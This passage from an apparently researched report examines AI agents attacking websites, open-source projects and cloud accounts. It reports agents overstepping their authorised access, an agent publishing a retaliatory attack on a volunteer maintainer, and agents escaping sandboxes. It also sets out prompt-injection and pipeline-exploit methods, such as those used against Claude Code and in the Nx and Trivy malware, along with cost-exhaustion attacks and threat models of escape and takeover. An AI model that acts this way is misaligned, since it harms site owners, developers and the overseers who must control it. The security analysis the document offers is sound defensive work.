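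Three days later, OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and acknowledged that its models had accessed Australian government websites "in ways they were not authorised to". The admission establishes that OpenAI was responsible and that its agent lacked permission. It is consistent with Martin's finding, because a site's owner can forbid access to a page but leave it open by mistake.

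The evidence about who was responsible is uneven across these cases:

| Site | What the agents obtained | Evidence that they were OpenAI's |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | Public and non-public statistics | OpenAI's admission |
| AIHW | Nothing known from the hacking attempts | Targets, methods and timing shared with the wiki agents |
| Data USA | Nothing known from the hacking attempts | Targets, methods and timing shared with the wiki agents |
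| University of New Mexico | Nothing known from the hacking attempts | Similar behaviour, but no direct link to the wiki agents |

OpenAI's responses strengthen the evidence for the last three attempts but do not confirm each one. The company told Martin that much of the activity Transluce described overlapped with cases it was already investigating, and that it had contacted the two affected American organisations.

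### The agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026 an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun proposed a small change to make matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts, slightly faster. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the proposal because the project had reserved that task for human contributors, according to PC Gamer. Willison (2026) recounts that the agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written, which accused Shambaugh of prejudice.

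The agent's operator later came forward anonymously. In a post preserved by Longterm Wiki, Shambaugh reports that the operator called the agent a social experiment to find out whether it could contribute to scientific software. The operator ran the agent in a sandbox and gave it separate accounts, which protected the operator's personal data but not the people the agent might write about. The operator also switched between models from several companies so that no single provider could see everything the agent was doing. The agent kept running for six days after the attack appeared, and the operator did not explain why.

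Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the technology site Ars Technica then covered the dispute and attributed to him sentences he had never written. The site admitted that AI had fabricated them. Shambaugh's blog blocks AI programs from reading it, and he suspects that a chatbot invented the quotations when it could not open the page.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how much the agent decided by itself, because they depend on the word of an anonymous operator. The agent's motive is also unclear, since the post reads as retaliation but may have been an attempt to get a decision reversed.

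### How the agents chose their targets

The Australian sites and Data USA attracted agents because they held answers to the questions the agents were given. An agent that needs one obscure figure has few places to look, and the question may name the place. A follow-up by Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, matched traffic to a published test question that told the model to use the US Department of Education's civil rights data. On 17 June, agents made more than 200,000 requests to the website for that data, including one simple, unsuccessful hacking attempt. The department saw no effect on its services.

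*OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites* (Smalley, 2026) describes an investigation by the security firm Asymmetric, which found that OpenAI's agents had taken data from 55 sites. These included the FBI's crime statistics site and the Mayo Clinic's site, and most of the data was public.

In AISI's test, the agent reached the project through a mistaken search result, then targeted the maintainer only because the maintainer could approve a change. An agent could similarly target anyone with authority over something it needs, such as a company administrator who approves access requests.

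The agent chose the project because it offered a suitable task, and it wrote its attack on Shambaugh only after he refused its proposal. This makes the case harder to predict than the others, since a maintainer may refuse dozens of proposals before one refusal leads to an attack.

DSEWiki's software was useful to the agents, but the site had no answers for them. Willison wonders whether training had taught the models which wiki to use, but general knowledge may partly explain the choice. When the researchers who discovered the board asked another AI model, Kimi K3, for old wikis that accept edits in this unusual way, it listed the right software second. An agent could have recalled the software the same way and then looked for a site that ran it. The moderator became an obstacle later, by deleting the agents' pages.

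### Why small sites and volunteers are more exposed

Large firms pay people to watch for trouble, and AISI's staff began reviewing its agents' activity within minutes of an alert. DSEWiki's moderator noticed the first wave of posts after nine days, and then had to delete pages by hand while thousands of agents added more. An agent can make another edit with almost no effort, but a person has to spend time on each deletion. Software maintainers face the same imbalance, and PC Gamer describes matplotlib's volunteers as already coping with a large amount of AI-written code.

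Old software also makes websites more exposed. A company would normally replace a program from the early 2000s or put it behind a login, but nobody has much reason to spend money on a wiki that gets two edits a year. Until agents arrived, neglecting such a wiki did little harm.

Open projects also depend on trusting strangers. Matplotlib marks some tasks as suitable for beginners because it wants new contributors. A project that accepted changes only from people it already knew would be safer from false identities, but it would eventually run out of maintainers. Matplotlib's maintainers also work under their own names, and a volunteer whom an agent attacks by name has no press office to respond.

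Small targets also tend to be the last to learn of an incident. OpenAI took twelve weeks to report the Medicare incident even to Services Australia, a national government agency, and then sent the report to a public mailbox. OpenAI says it has contacted dozens of affected organisations. It told Martin that it was dealing with the most serious incidents first, that it was only now expanding its work to cases such as spammed websites, and that the whole review would take months.

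### What a hosting provider can do

Unlike the owners of small sites, a host can watch many sites at once. The simplest protection for a site like DSEWiki is a limit on the total number of edits. A cap of 50 edits a day would have stopped almost all of the June flood on its first day, and no human editor would have noticed it. A limit for each network address would work less well, because agents can spread their requests over many addresses.

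The host could also have blocked edits from large cloud providers, the source of nearly all these edits. That would shut out some legitimate users, such as people who connect through a privacy service, so it suits a dormant wiki better than a busy one. For sites that nobody has edited in years, the host could switch off editing until the owner asks for it back. It should also keep dated backups, which would have let the moderator restore the whole wiki to its state on 23 May, removing the agents' "ZZZ" copies and every other change made since.

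Code-hosting sites are harder to protect because they are open to contributions from strangers. They could show maintainers how old each account is and disregard reviews from accounts created that week. This would have made the false reviewer in AISI's test less effective, though an agent could create its accounts in advance. CAPTCHAs offer less protection, since GPT-5.6 Sol solved four of them. A host can remove an abusive post and suspend the account behind it, but only the operator or the model's provider can stop the agent. MJ Rathbun's operator had set the agent up so that no provider saw all of its activity.

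Services that open pages for other people need limits as well. Agents reached some of their targets through the security service that Transluce studied and through Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive. A website that receives such a request gets the relay's address, not the agent's, so blocking that address may also shut out honest researchers and archivists. The relay's operators are better placed to act because they can see one user requesting thousands of pages from a single site. Cable and colleagues found similar traffic on the security service as late as 16 September, almost two weeks after the wiki case became public.

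## Agents that attack other agents

An AI agent with permissions in a cloud account is worth attacking. Breaking into an ordinary server usually takes a software flaw or a stolen credential, but with prompt injection an attacker may only need to write something that the agent will read. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Mostafavi, 2026), a survey of 206 publications, explains that ordinary programs keep the data they process separate from the commands they run, while an agent receives both as plain language.

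Agents also hold credentials. Krebs on Security (2026) quotes the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly, who found hundreds of control servers for agents exposed online. An intruder on one of these servers could read every credential the agent used and months of private messages. The intruder could also change what the agent showed its owner, and copy data through the agent's usual connections so that it looked like normal traffic. Attackers look for such servers. *Caught in the Wild* (Fogel and Cohen, 2026) reports that a decoy imitating one received its first probes within minutes of being set up.

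### hackerbot-claw

Many software projects on GitHub automatically test the changes that strangers propose. The tests run on a temporary machine that may hold credentials for changing the project's code or publishing new versions. Some projects make the mistake of running the stranger's code with the project's own permissions, or of inserting the stranger's text into a command.

In February 2026, an account called hackerbot-claw searched for this mistake. It described itself as an "autonomous security research agent" running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The software company Datadog, one of its targets, later retrieved the account's activity log. In *When an AI agent came knocking*, Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper count 16 proposed changes, two bug reports and eight comments across nine code repositories between 27 February and 2 March.

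Sharma (2026), in *hackerbot-claw*, an analysis from the security company StepSecurity, examines seven of the targets:

| Target | What the attacker exploited | Result |
|---|---|---|
| awesome-go | A test that ran strangers' code | Stole a credential that could change the project |
| Akri | A script that strangers could alter | Ran its own commands |
| Datadog's code scanner | File names inserted into a command | Ran its own commands and added a harmless change |
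| Trivy | A build step that strangers could alter | An intruder took over the repository |
| A Microsoft AI project | A branch name inserted into a command | Probably ran its own commands |
| RustPython | A branch name inserted into a command | The command started but failed because of an encoding error |
| Ambient Code's platform | Instructions that an AI reviewer reads | The reviewer refused |

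Sharma's post puts the number of successes at four, five and six in different places. The first four in the table are clear.

Datadog's account shows how a company can limit the damage from an attack that gets through. An AI system that screens proposed changes raised an alert 33 seconds after the first malicious one arrived. The alert didn't block anything, and a second attempt 18 minutes later ran the attacker's commands on a test machine. But that machine held no critical secrets, and Datadog's rules for all its repositories kept the attacker from changing the main copy of the code or its releases. Engineers fixed the flaw about 11 hours after the first attempt.

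Trivy, a program that looks for security flaws in other software, had much weaker limits. Its test machine held a credential that worked across the repositories of Trivy's owner, Aqua Security. *Hackerbot-Claw* (Cohen, 2026) reports that the intruder made Trivy's repository private, deleted 97 releases and published a malicious add-on for a code editor, all in under 45 minutes. Users who downloaded Trivy directly from GitHub had trouble getting it while Aqua Security restored the files. The test didn't need such a powerful credential, so least privilege would have prevented most of the damage.

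hackerbot-claw may not have stolen that credential, however. BoostSecurity Labs' *MegaGame10418* describes another account that attacked Trivy in a similar way about five hours before hackerbot-claw's campaign began, and probably obtained the credential then. Sharma dates the theft to hackerbot-claw's own attempt a day later. A Trivy maintainer believes that the same attacker was behind both accounts. If BoostSecurity Labs is right, the most damaging part of the campaign may have started with a conventional script. The attacker also came back. Proulx (2026), in *20 Days Later*, reports that the attacker regained access to Aqua Security's GitHub organisation in March, by a route that investigators had not yet identified.

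It is also doubtful that the agent worked alone. Robinson (2026) calls the campaign autonomous in *Active Exploitation of Weak GitHub Actions Configurations*, an advisory to open-source developers. Cohen calls this highly likely in the summary, but concludes in the detailed analysis that a person chose the targets and strategy and used a model to carry out the attacks. The evidence better supports Cohen's detailed analysis. The account once copied a project and uploaded a change to it within 11 seconds, which suggests automation. But someone manually started ten of the 69 updates to its profile page, in four separate sessions, and made the automatic updates less frequent shortly after the Trivy theft.

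### When it met an AI code reviewer

Ambient Code used Anthropic's Claude Code to review proposed changes. Before each review, Claude read the project's file of standing instructions. hackerbot-claw proposed a change that replaced this file with instructions to edit the project's front page, save the edit and post a fake approval.

Claude recognised the prompt injection, refused to follow it and warned the maintainers. Twelve minutes later the attacker tried again, presenting the instructions as ordinary project policy. Claude refused again, in a review that took 89 seconds and cost 39 cents. Datadog's agent for sorting bug reports, which also ran on Claude, ignored instructions in two false reports. One was to label every open report, and the other was to add the attacker to the list of people responsible for the code.

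Claude's refusal was one of three defences that held, although Sharma calls it the only one. Ambient Code had restricted Claude to a few commands for reading and commenting, so Claude could not have changed any files even if it had obeyed. Datadog's repository rules also held, after the attacker had already run commands. But Ambient Code had made one serious mistake by letting any GitHub user start a review with write permission, which Anthropic's documentation warns against.

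Four refusals are also too few to show that a model is safe. Hamsen and colleagues cite estimates of how often an attacker gets at least one injection past a model. With 100 attempts, the figure is 21.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 40.7% for the older Sonnet 4.5. For the smaller Haiku 4.5, it is 58.4% with only ten. If every attempt against Sonnet 4.5 had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 0.5%, and the model would refuse four in a row about 98% of the time. An attacking agent can easily make a hundred attempts and learn from each failure, so a project still needs the restrictions on what its reviewer can do.

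### Turning developers' own agents against them

The malicious Trivy add-on was a more ambitious attack on agents. NVD's *CVE-2026-28353 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, confirms that it contained code to make AI coding agents on the victim's computer collect and send out sensitive information. Cohen found that it tried to start five assistants with their permission checks switched off. It then gave them a prompt of about 2,000 words that presented stealing credentials as a compulsory legal investigation. A second version told the assistants to upload what they found to the developer's own GitHub account. Cohen found no public repositories of the kind this would have created, so the second version may have had no victims.

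Attackers had already tried this on a large scale six months earlier. On 26 August 2025, they published malicious versions of Nx, a set of software build tools that developers install about 6 million times a week. Investigators call the attack s1ngularity, after the names of the repositories it created. Strumpflohner explains in *S1ngularity*, the Nx team's account, that the attackers exploited an automatic check that inserted the title of a proposed change into a command. From there they stole the credential for publishing Nx. The malicious versions were available for four hours.

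Anyone who installed one of the malicious packages also ran a script that searched for credentials and uploaded them to a public repository in the victim's own GitHub account. If the script found Claude, Gemini or Amazon Q on the computer, it prompted the assistant to search for other sensitive files, so the attackers didn't have to supply or pay for a model.

Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* measures how well this worked, using data from more than a thousand victims. About half had at least one of the assistants installed. Many assistants lacked credit or a working login, and Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests sent to it. Gemini's default limits on which folders it could read stopped almost a quarter of its searches. Other assistants searched only the folder that contained Nx and found nothing sensitive. Overall, the assistants helped steal data in less than a quarter of cases.

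The attackers rewrote their prompt at least twice during those four hours. In one version, they told the assistant that it was an authorised penetration tester, which led to more refusals. A similar pretext worked on Claude in the espionage campaign that Anthropic detected the following month, so a model's refusal in one case does not reliably predict its response in another.

Ordinary malware caused most of the damage. The attack leaked more than 2,000 working secrets, but Wiz found fewer than 100 in the 20,000 files that the assistants had helped select. Almost 90% of the stolen GitHub credentials still worked more than a day after GitHub removed the repositories that exposed them. In a second wave, attackers used stolen GitHub credentials to make over 6,700 private repositories public.

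Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* describes an attack that spread to one victim's cloud account. An employee's code editor installed the malicious software during an update, and the software stole the employee's GitHub credential. An intruder used the credential to reach the system that installs the company's software on AWS. That system requested temporary AWS credentials as needed, which is normally safer than storing a permanent key. But the role behind those credentials could create new administrators, so the intruder created one. Less than 72 hours after the first theft, the intruder had full control of the company's AWS account, and went on to copy files and shut down production servers and databases. The company detected the activity on the third day and removed the intruder.

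This attack reached the control plane and deliberately destroyed working systems, which the spies of 2025 and the Sysdig intruder did not do. But an AI agent played little part in it. The malware prompted the assistant on the employee's computer to look for files, but stole the important credential without the assistant's help. A role that could only update existing systems would have prevented the attacker from moving from the build system to administrator access.

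The Nx team has since replaced its stored publishing credential with a direct link between GitHub and the package registry. A person must now approve each release, and outside contributors need approval before their changes can trigger automated tests.

### From a web page to a cloud account

An attacker can sometimes reach a cloud account through an agent without installing anything. Suppose a theatre runs an agent on a rented server to answer customers' emails and open the links in them. Cloud servers can usually get temporary credentials from an internal service, so the owner doesn't have to store keys on them. The service accepts any request that comes from the server itself. If a linked page contains instructions that lead the agent to request the credentials and include them in its reply, the attacker can use the server's permissions from elsewhere.

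Security specialists call this weakness server-side request forgery, and it is older than AI agents. An intruder used it in 2019 to steal data from the American bank Capital One through an ordinary web application. Agents add a new way to trigger it, because an attacker can ask in plain language and reword the request if it fails. Mostafavi lists it among the threats to agents, but neither hackerbot-claw nor the s1ngularity attackers relied on it.

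This attack is best stopped outside the model. The tool that opens links can refuse all internal addresses, regardless of what the agent has read. AWS also offers a version of its credential service that requires a preliminary request, which most simple link-opening tools can't make. An agent that can run any command on the machine could still make that request, and the damage would then depend on the machine's permissions. At Hugging Face, those permissions were narrow enough to hold back one of the agents.

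### Making an agent waste money

An attacker can also harm an agent's owner through resource exhaustion, without taking control of the agent or stealing anything. Companies usually pay for AI models by the token, a piece of text that is often shorter than a word. Agents commonly resend the task's history to the model at every step. *Bounded Autonomy* (2026) describes how an attacker can exploit this by slipping useless text into a tool's results. If the text adds 10,000 tokens and the agent takes 20 more steps, the model processes 200,000 extra tokens.

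Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Max Tokens*, tested how far a malicious tool could increase an agent's costs. They built a tool server that offered the same functions as a normal one and eventually returned the right result. They changed only the text the agent reads, so that the agent kept making wordy calls to the tool. A search algorithm looked for the wordings that cost the most while still letting the agent finish its task.

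The researchers tested the attack on six models with two standard collections of tool-using tasks. It raised the cost of a query by up to 658 times and energy use by 100 to 560 times. The highest figure is a poor guide to a typical query, and the attacker must first get the victim to connect to the malicious tool. But the owner of an affected agent might notice only the higher bill, because the agent still finishes its work. *Clawdrain* (2026) observes that researchers rarely measure an agent's resource use separately from its success at the task. A company that monitors only success would also miss the extra resource use.

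The attack also took up 35–74% of the graphics processor memory used to keep track of text while a model processes it. On shared machines, this could slow other customers' agents too.

An example with invented numbers shows why a spending limit solves only part of the problem. Suppose an attacker's agent sends 1,000 requests to a company's agent. Each request costs the attacker $0.01 and causes $2 of model and tool use. The attacker spends $10 and the company loses $2,000, or $200 for every dollar the attacker spends. The company could set a cap of $100, after which its agent stops:

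| | No cap | $100 cap |
|---|---|---|
| Requests the agent handles | 1,000 | 50 |
| Attacker's cost for those requests | $10 | $0.50 |
| Company's cost | $2,000 | $100 |
| Service | Keeps running | Stops after 50 requests |

The cap saves the company $1,900, but the attacker can now shut down the service for 50 cents. If the cap resets every day, the attacker can repeat this daily for about $15 a month. *Bounded Autonomy* counts both interrupted tasks and higher bills among an attacker's goals. A small shop would probably prefer an interruption to an unlimited bill, while a hospital might choose to pay. A separate limit for each sender would make the attack harder, though an attacker could open more accounts.

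Zhou and colleagues measured these effects on test tasks, not on a company's working service. Agents have exhausted real systems, but apparently by accident, as when OpenAI's agents overloaded the company's package server in July 2026. The people behind hackerbot-claw and s1ngularity wanted credentials, which are usually worth more to a thief than running up a victim's bill. Deliberate cost attacks between agents are therefore plausible and well supported by experiments, but there is much less evidence of them in practice than of credential theft.

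### Counterattack with planted instructions

Defenders can use prompt injection too. An attacking agent has to read what its target sends back, so the target can include instructions that mislead it. *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) describes Mantis, a system that does this. Mantis attracts attacking agents with deliberately weak decoy services. When it detects an automated attack, it adds instructions to the decoys' replies. These can disrupt the attack or get the agent to give the defender access to the attacker's machine. In experiments, Mantis worked more than 95% of the time.

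Those experiments used models from 2024, and attackers can train or instruct newer ones to ignore such tricks. Claude refused hackerbot-claw's instructions, which suggests that a crude injection would often fail against a current model. But Britain's NCSC reports that many attackers use cheap open models, and these may be easier to mislead. The figure for Haiku 4.5 suggests that smaller models generally are. A defender can also plant instructions in many files and needs only one of them to work.

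Most evidence that counterattacks work comes from laboratories. In the break-ins at Hugging Face and Trivy, defenders stopped the attackers in ordinary ways, such as removing their access and fixing the flaws that had let them in.

Counterattacks can also harm the wrong party. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran many of their commands from a container belonging to an innocent customer of Modal. If Hugging Face had planted an instruction to delete everything on the attacker's machine, it might have destroyed that customer's work and the evidence that later helped identify the source. An instruction planted on a public page can reach a customer's shopping assistant or a researcher's agent. Taking over another person's machine may be a crime, even in response to an attack.

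Automated defences might also escalate a misunderstanding. Suppose the theatre's security software mistakes a ticket agency's booking agent for an attacker and plants an instruction that sends the agent into an endless search. The agency's software detects the instruction, flags the theatre as an attacker and responds in the same way. Each company now has real evidence that the other attacked it, and both booking systems could fail before anyone looks at the logs. Nobody appears to have documented such an exchange, but AWS's October 2025 outage showed how automatic responses can make a failure worse when they react to each other's effects.

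The risk depends heavily on what a visiting agent would do if it followed the planted instruction. A notice to stop and report to its operator would do little more than delay an innocent agent. It might also turn some attackers away, since at least one of OpenAI's agents refused to join the attack on Hugging Face. An instruction to delete files or open a connection to the defender could do serious damage if it reached the wrong agent, so a person should confirm the target before such an instruction is used.

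## Threat models for agents that attack cloud systems

The attackers in these cases ranged from state-sponsored spies to an office agent that was only trying to fetch a document, so defenders can't prepare for a single kind of opponent. The main threat models for AI agents make different assumptions about the attacker and the target:

| Threat model | Attacker | What it can do | What it wants | What it threatens |
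|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-supporting agents | States and criminals, or an agent they have lost control of | Run long campaigns and find its own computing power and money | Secrets, money or sabotage | Companies, public services and possibly nuclear command systems |
| Military agents | States, or a weapon they have lost control of | Plan attacks and copy itself across networks | Coercion or retaliation | Electricity, water and fuel |
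| The agent as insider | Usually someone who directs or tricks a company's own agent | Use an insider's access at great speed and scale | Whatever that person wants | The systems that run the agent |
| Agent collectives | Anyone running many cooperating agents | Share discoveries and combine small weaknesses | Whatever the operator wants | Companies and their suppliers |
| Catalogues of weaknesses | Often left open | Varies by entry | Varies by entry | Systems built from several agents |

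### Agents that could support themselves

*Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents*, a report by Ee, Rosen and colleagues for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, sets out the most ambitious threat model. It covers AI systems that could run a whole hacking campaign without human direction, and do it as well as today's top criminal groups. To qualify, a system must be able to carry out an operation that would take ten experienced hackers several months and up to $1 million. The report extends current trends to reach a rough date of 2028–2030 for such systems.

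To keep operating, an agent of this kind would have to set up its own infrastructure, coordinate its copies, obtain computing power and money, avoid shutdown and adapt to new defences. Cloud accounts matter most as a source of the computing power it needs to run its model. The agent could rent machines, but large providers check who their customers are. Smaller marketplaces that take cryptocurrency check less, though they have far fewer machines. Stolen cloud credentials, which criminals already use to mine cryptocurrency, may be the easiest source because the account's owner pays the bill. A sudden jump in usage can expose the theft, so an agent would probably spread its work over many accounts and replace the ones it loses. It could earn money through paid work, or get it through fraud, theft or extortion, but it would then have to launder the proceeds, which often takes human helpers.

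Ee and colleagues also name two unlikely but extreme risks. One is an accidental nuclear crisis. Armed forces run some conventional and nuclear operations over the same networks, so an agent sent to disrupt conventional operations might also disable part of the nuclear ones. The government under attack could mistake this for the start of a nuclear strike and have only minutes to decide how to respond. The other risk is a lasting loss of control, in which an escaped agent supports itself and resists every attempt to shut it down. Ee and colleagues think early versions of such an agent would probably run out of money or computing power.

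Their report includes a fictional scenario, set in 2029, in which an American intelligence agency's agent escapes from a test sandbox through a flaw in the software that runs virtual machines. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents took control of the virtual machines around their sandboxes and reached the internet through a package server. The setting and much of the route matched the scenario, but the escape happened three years earlier.

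OpenAI's agents took over several of Hugging Face's clusters while running on computing power that OpenAI supplied, so they never had to support themselves. A defender who waits to prepare until agents can pay for their own computing power will therefore be too late.

### Military agents and critical infrastructure

In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar (2025) argue that states will build autonomous cyber-weapons and may lose control of them. They found that existing AI tools could already handle six of the seven stages of the Cyber Kill Chain, a standard description of an attack from scouting a target to achieving the final goal. The exception was the last stage, in which the attacker decides what to do with its access. They expected the remaining work to be mainly joining the tools together.

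States would aim hostile agents at electricity, water and fuel supplies, since threatening to cut these off gives them power over an opponent. A small state might also want an agent that retaliates automatically if an enemy destroys its government. Unlike a runaway tank, which eventually needs fuel, a runaway agent could keep going by copying itself to other machines. If it spread over thousands of them, removing some would not stop it.

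One objection is that large AI models are hard to hide, because their files can take up hundreds of gigabytes, about 100,000 times as much as WannaCry, the malicious program that spread worldwide in 2017. Dubber and Lazar reply that thieves have moved hundreds of gigabytes out of large companies without anyone noticing in time. This answers only part of the objection, because a hidden copy also has to run on powerful chips, whose owner may notice the load. Dubber and Lazar concede that a model split between distant machines would be slow.

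Like the attacker in the threat model, the spies who used Claude in 2025 worked for a state, but they wanted information and chose their own targets. No agent in the documented cases attacked a power or water system, although Claude Mythos Preview broke into a simulated industrial system. When a war reached cloud data centres in March 2026, drones caused the damage. The evidence therefore supports the threat model's claims about what agents can do better than its claims about how states will use them. The threat model also focuses on governments, while the most serious loss of control so far happened at a company testing its own products.

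### The company's own agent as the attacker

The agenda by Gekker and colleagues begins with attacks by agents already running inside a company. An employee, a criminal or another AI system could direct or trick an agent into attacking the systems that host it. Security teams usually expect insiders to be few and trusted, and outsiders to be numerous but restricted, whereas a company's agents can be numerous and have broad access. These agents might not need to contact the attacker for instructions, so there may be no suspicious outside traffic to detect.

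Companies often require a second person to approve a risky action, because two people rarely make the same mistake. Under this model, having one agent review another is a weaker check, because agents trained on similar data may share blind spots. In Irregular's simulated company, for example, a writing agent talked a reviewing agent into releasing passwords.

OpenAI's July tests fit the model closely. In an attack separate from the one on Hugging Face, agents replaced a trusted program image in the package server's store with their own version so that the machine they had been told to hack would load it. OpenAI found no sign that any machine loaded it. Ten days later, other agents created public entry points in OpenAI's cloud account that may have exposed a small part of its internal systems.

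The model's main gap is that it defines the problem as an attack directed by someone, and nobody directed those agents. Gekker and colleagues do say in a note that most of the same work would help if an agent attacked by itself. They also concentrate on harm to the host. OpenAI was the host in July, but Hugging Face also suffered a break-in.

### Many agents with small discoveries

After the July attack, OpenAI warned that criminals and states would build "autonomous offensive agent collectives", groups of agents that share what they find. Such a group can combine weaknesses that look harmless when a security team assesses them one at a time. During the attack, for example, one agent shared a production credential from Hugging Face, and another used it with unrelated public web services to obtain keys to cloud storage.

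An example with invented numbers shows why sharing matters. Suppose a break-in requires three separate discoveries, and each agent has a 1% chance of making any one of them. A single agent has one chance in a million of making all three. If 500 agents work separately, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 1 in 2,000. If they share everything, only one agent needs to make each discovery. The chance that at least one agent makes a given discovery is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99.3%, so the chance that the group makes all three is about 98%.

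Real agents would do worse than in this example, because copies of one model tend to miss the same things. Discoveries are also less evenly spread among real agents. In July, a single agent made two of the key ones. Still, the example suggests that cutting off communication between agents can protect a system even when its individual flaws remain.

OpenAI wrote this model after the event, so the model did not predict it. The model does fit other cases, such as the agents that shared answers on DSEWiki and the agents in AISI's test that left instructions for later agents. It does little to explain the Sysdig case, which involved a single intruder. OpenAI stresses what outside attackers may do with collectives, although the collective in July was OpenAI's own.

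### What the catalogues leave out

Other researchers list weaknesses without starting from a particular attacker. OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software flaws, publishes a top-ten list of weaknesses in AI agents. According to *MCP-38* (2026), the list includes hijacked goals, abuse of identities and permissions, and unexpected code execution. The July attack involved the last two, and hackerbot-claw tried to hijack the goals of an AI code reviewer.

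MAESTRO, a method from the Cloud Security Alliance, has designers examine a system layer by layer. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a payment system for agents, lists seven layers: the AI models, the data, the software that runs the agents, the infrastructure, monitoring, security and compliance, and the wider ecosystem of agents. At OpenAI, a designer using this list would have had to consider the package server under infrastructure and contact between agents under the ecosystem, but might still not have thought of a message board. *MCPThreatHive* (2026) notes that MAESTRO has no automated way to detect threats, so it helps only at the design stage.

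*Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide* (2025) came close to anticipating the behavior of OpenAI's agents, which began leaving notes for each other nine months after it appeared. It warned that groups of agents could learn over time to probe and exploit safety measures, even if nobody had hacked them or planted instructions. It also gave the example of an agent confused by messages from several others on a shared message board, though that example didn't involve recruitment for an attack.

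*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) compared 16 security frameworks against a list of 193 threats. The frameworks did worst on non-determinism, followed by data leakage. Non-determinism means that an agent may act differently when given the same task twice, so a company could test an agent a hundred times and still not see how it will act on a later run. Five of the threats appeared in none of the frameworks.

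OWASP's agent security material had the highest coverage, at 65.3%, but that figure probably overstates how much it covers. The researchers scored each threat on a three-point scale and expected an average of at least 2. If the percentage is the average score divided by 3, then 65.3% is an average of 1.96, and a framework that covered nothing would still get 33%. This would also explain how the paper can report 65.3% coverage and still find that no framework covers most of any category.

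The list is uneven. An AI model proposed about 1,700 threats, and a specialist in AI agents checked them. The final version includes agents that escape from their containers to attack their neighbours, but also monitoring dashboards that don't record how blind users navigate them. A framework's average is therefore a poor guide to whether it covers the worst dangers. Some entries match real failures well. For example, OpenAI had given many sandboxes the same credential, and one entry covers agents that share a key, which makes it impossible to tell from the logs which of them did what.

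### Accidents and bystanders

Most of these models are based on what the attacker wants, which assumes that it wants to attack. OpenAI's agents overloaded the package server without meaning to, and the assistant that removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list was only trying to book a class. In such cases, it is more useful to ask what task the agent has and what is blocking it. Ee and colleagues come closest to this approach, because they count an accidental outage caused by several agents as one way operators can lose control. However, their agents are already cyber-weapons, while the gym's customer was using an ordinary assistant.

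The models are also of little use to bystanders. Companies usually begin a threat model with the assets they own that are worth stealing. That would not have helped DSEWiki, Modal's customer or the developers in AISI's test foresee the risk, because agents used them as a means to something else. The owner of a small site should therefore also consider how an agent pursuing another goal could use the site, for example to store messages, relay traffic or operate under a trusted name.

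### Is anything new except speed and scale?

A sceptic could argue that these problems are old. The agents at Hugging Face used leaked credentials, excessive permissions and programs that trusted a stranger's file, all of which human attackers have exploited for decades. Britain's NCSC saw no new kinds of weakness in the attacks reported to it, and OpenAI concedes that collectives "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions". On this view, companies need to follow the advice they already have. Dubber and Lazar agree that much of their advice is old and that operators often ignore it because of the cost.

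Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) reply in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that lower costs are enough to change who is at risk. Skilled attackers are scarce, so they have had to choose between focusing on a few valuable targets and launching crude attacks on thousands of others. Agents make it affordable to tailor an attack to each victim, even if most attempts fail.

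AI agents can make it profitable to attack targets that aren't worth a human expert's fee. Suppose a small clinic's data is worth $20,000 to a criminal and an attack has a 2% chance of success, so an attempt is worth $400 on average. A criminal who hired an expert for $5,000 would lose money on average. One who ran an agent for $168, the price of a typical GPT-6.2 Astra run against AISI's hardest simulated network, would make an average profit of $232, even though the clinic's defences are the same.

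Zhuo and colleagues acknowledged in February 2026 that agents might not routinely find zero-days. By July, OpenAI's agents had found and used several. Sceptics can answer that people find zero-days too, and they are largely right about which precautions work. They are less convincing about who needs those precautions and how quickly. A clinic too small to interest an expert attacker, or a company that checks its alerts only on weekdays, could once accept risks that are now much larger. The motive can also be new. Security teams are used to accidents and to deliberate attacks, but they rarely see an agent search for stolen credentials when nobody intended an attack.

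### A threat model for a hospital group

Suppose a group of four hospitals keeps its patient records in one cloud region. The records system runs in three availability zones, with its backups in the same cloud account. The group also has an AI agent that books appointments and merges duplicate records.

The group should start with what patients need. Doctors and nurses have to see medicines, allergies and recent test results within minutes, while billing can wait for days. The records also have to be right. An allergy list that someone has quietly changed may be even more dangerous than a missing one, because staff will trust it, whereas they can see that a list is missing and ask the patient.

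| Source of harm | What it can do | What it wants | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals using agents | Use a stolen credential to find wider permissions | Money | Theft or deletion of records and backups |
| The group's booking agent | Change records with valid permissions | To finish its task | Two patients' records merged into one |
| A stranger's agent | Flood the patient website or get around its login | A fact or a file | No online bookings, or leaked data |
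| A hostile state | Use zero-days and choose its moment | Pressure during a conflict | No records at any hospital during an emergency |
| A fault in the region | Stop services that all three zones share | Nothing | No records until the provider recovers |

The regional fault doesn't require an attacker, but it gives the group a minimum outage to plan for. Microsoft's email outage lasted almost 24 hours, so the hospitals should be able to treat patients for at least a day without the records system. Three zones wouldn't protect the database from someone who deleted it with a valid credential, because the deletion would apply in every zone. The same credential might also let them delete the backups.

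Next, the group should trace complete paths to the records. An audit might find that a contractor has published a key that can only read reports, that one of those reports contains a password for a test server, and that a script on the test server holds an administrator's credential. Three teams might each rate their own finding as minor, but agents that share their discoveries could combine all three in an afternoon.

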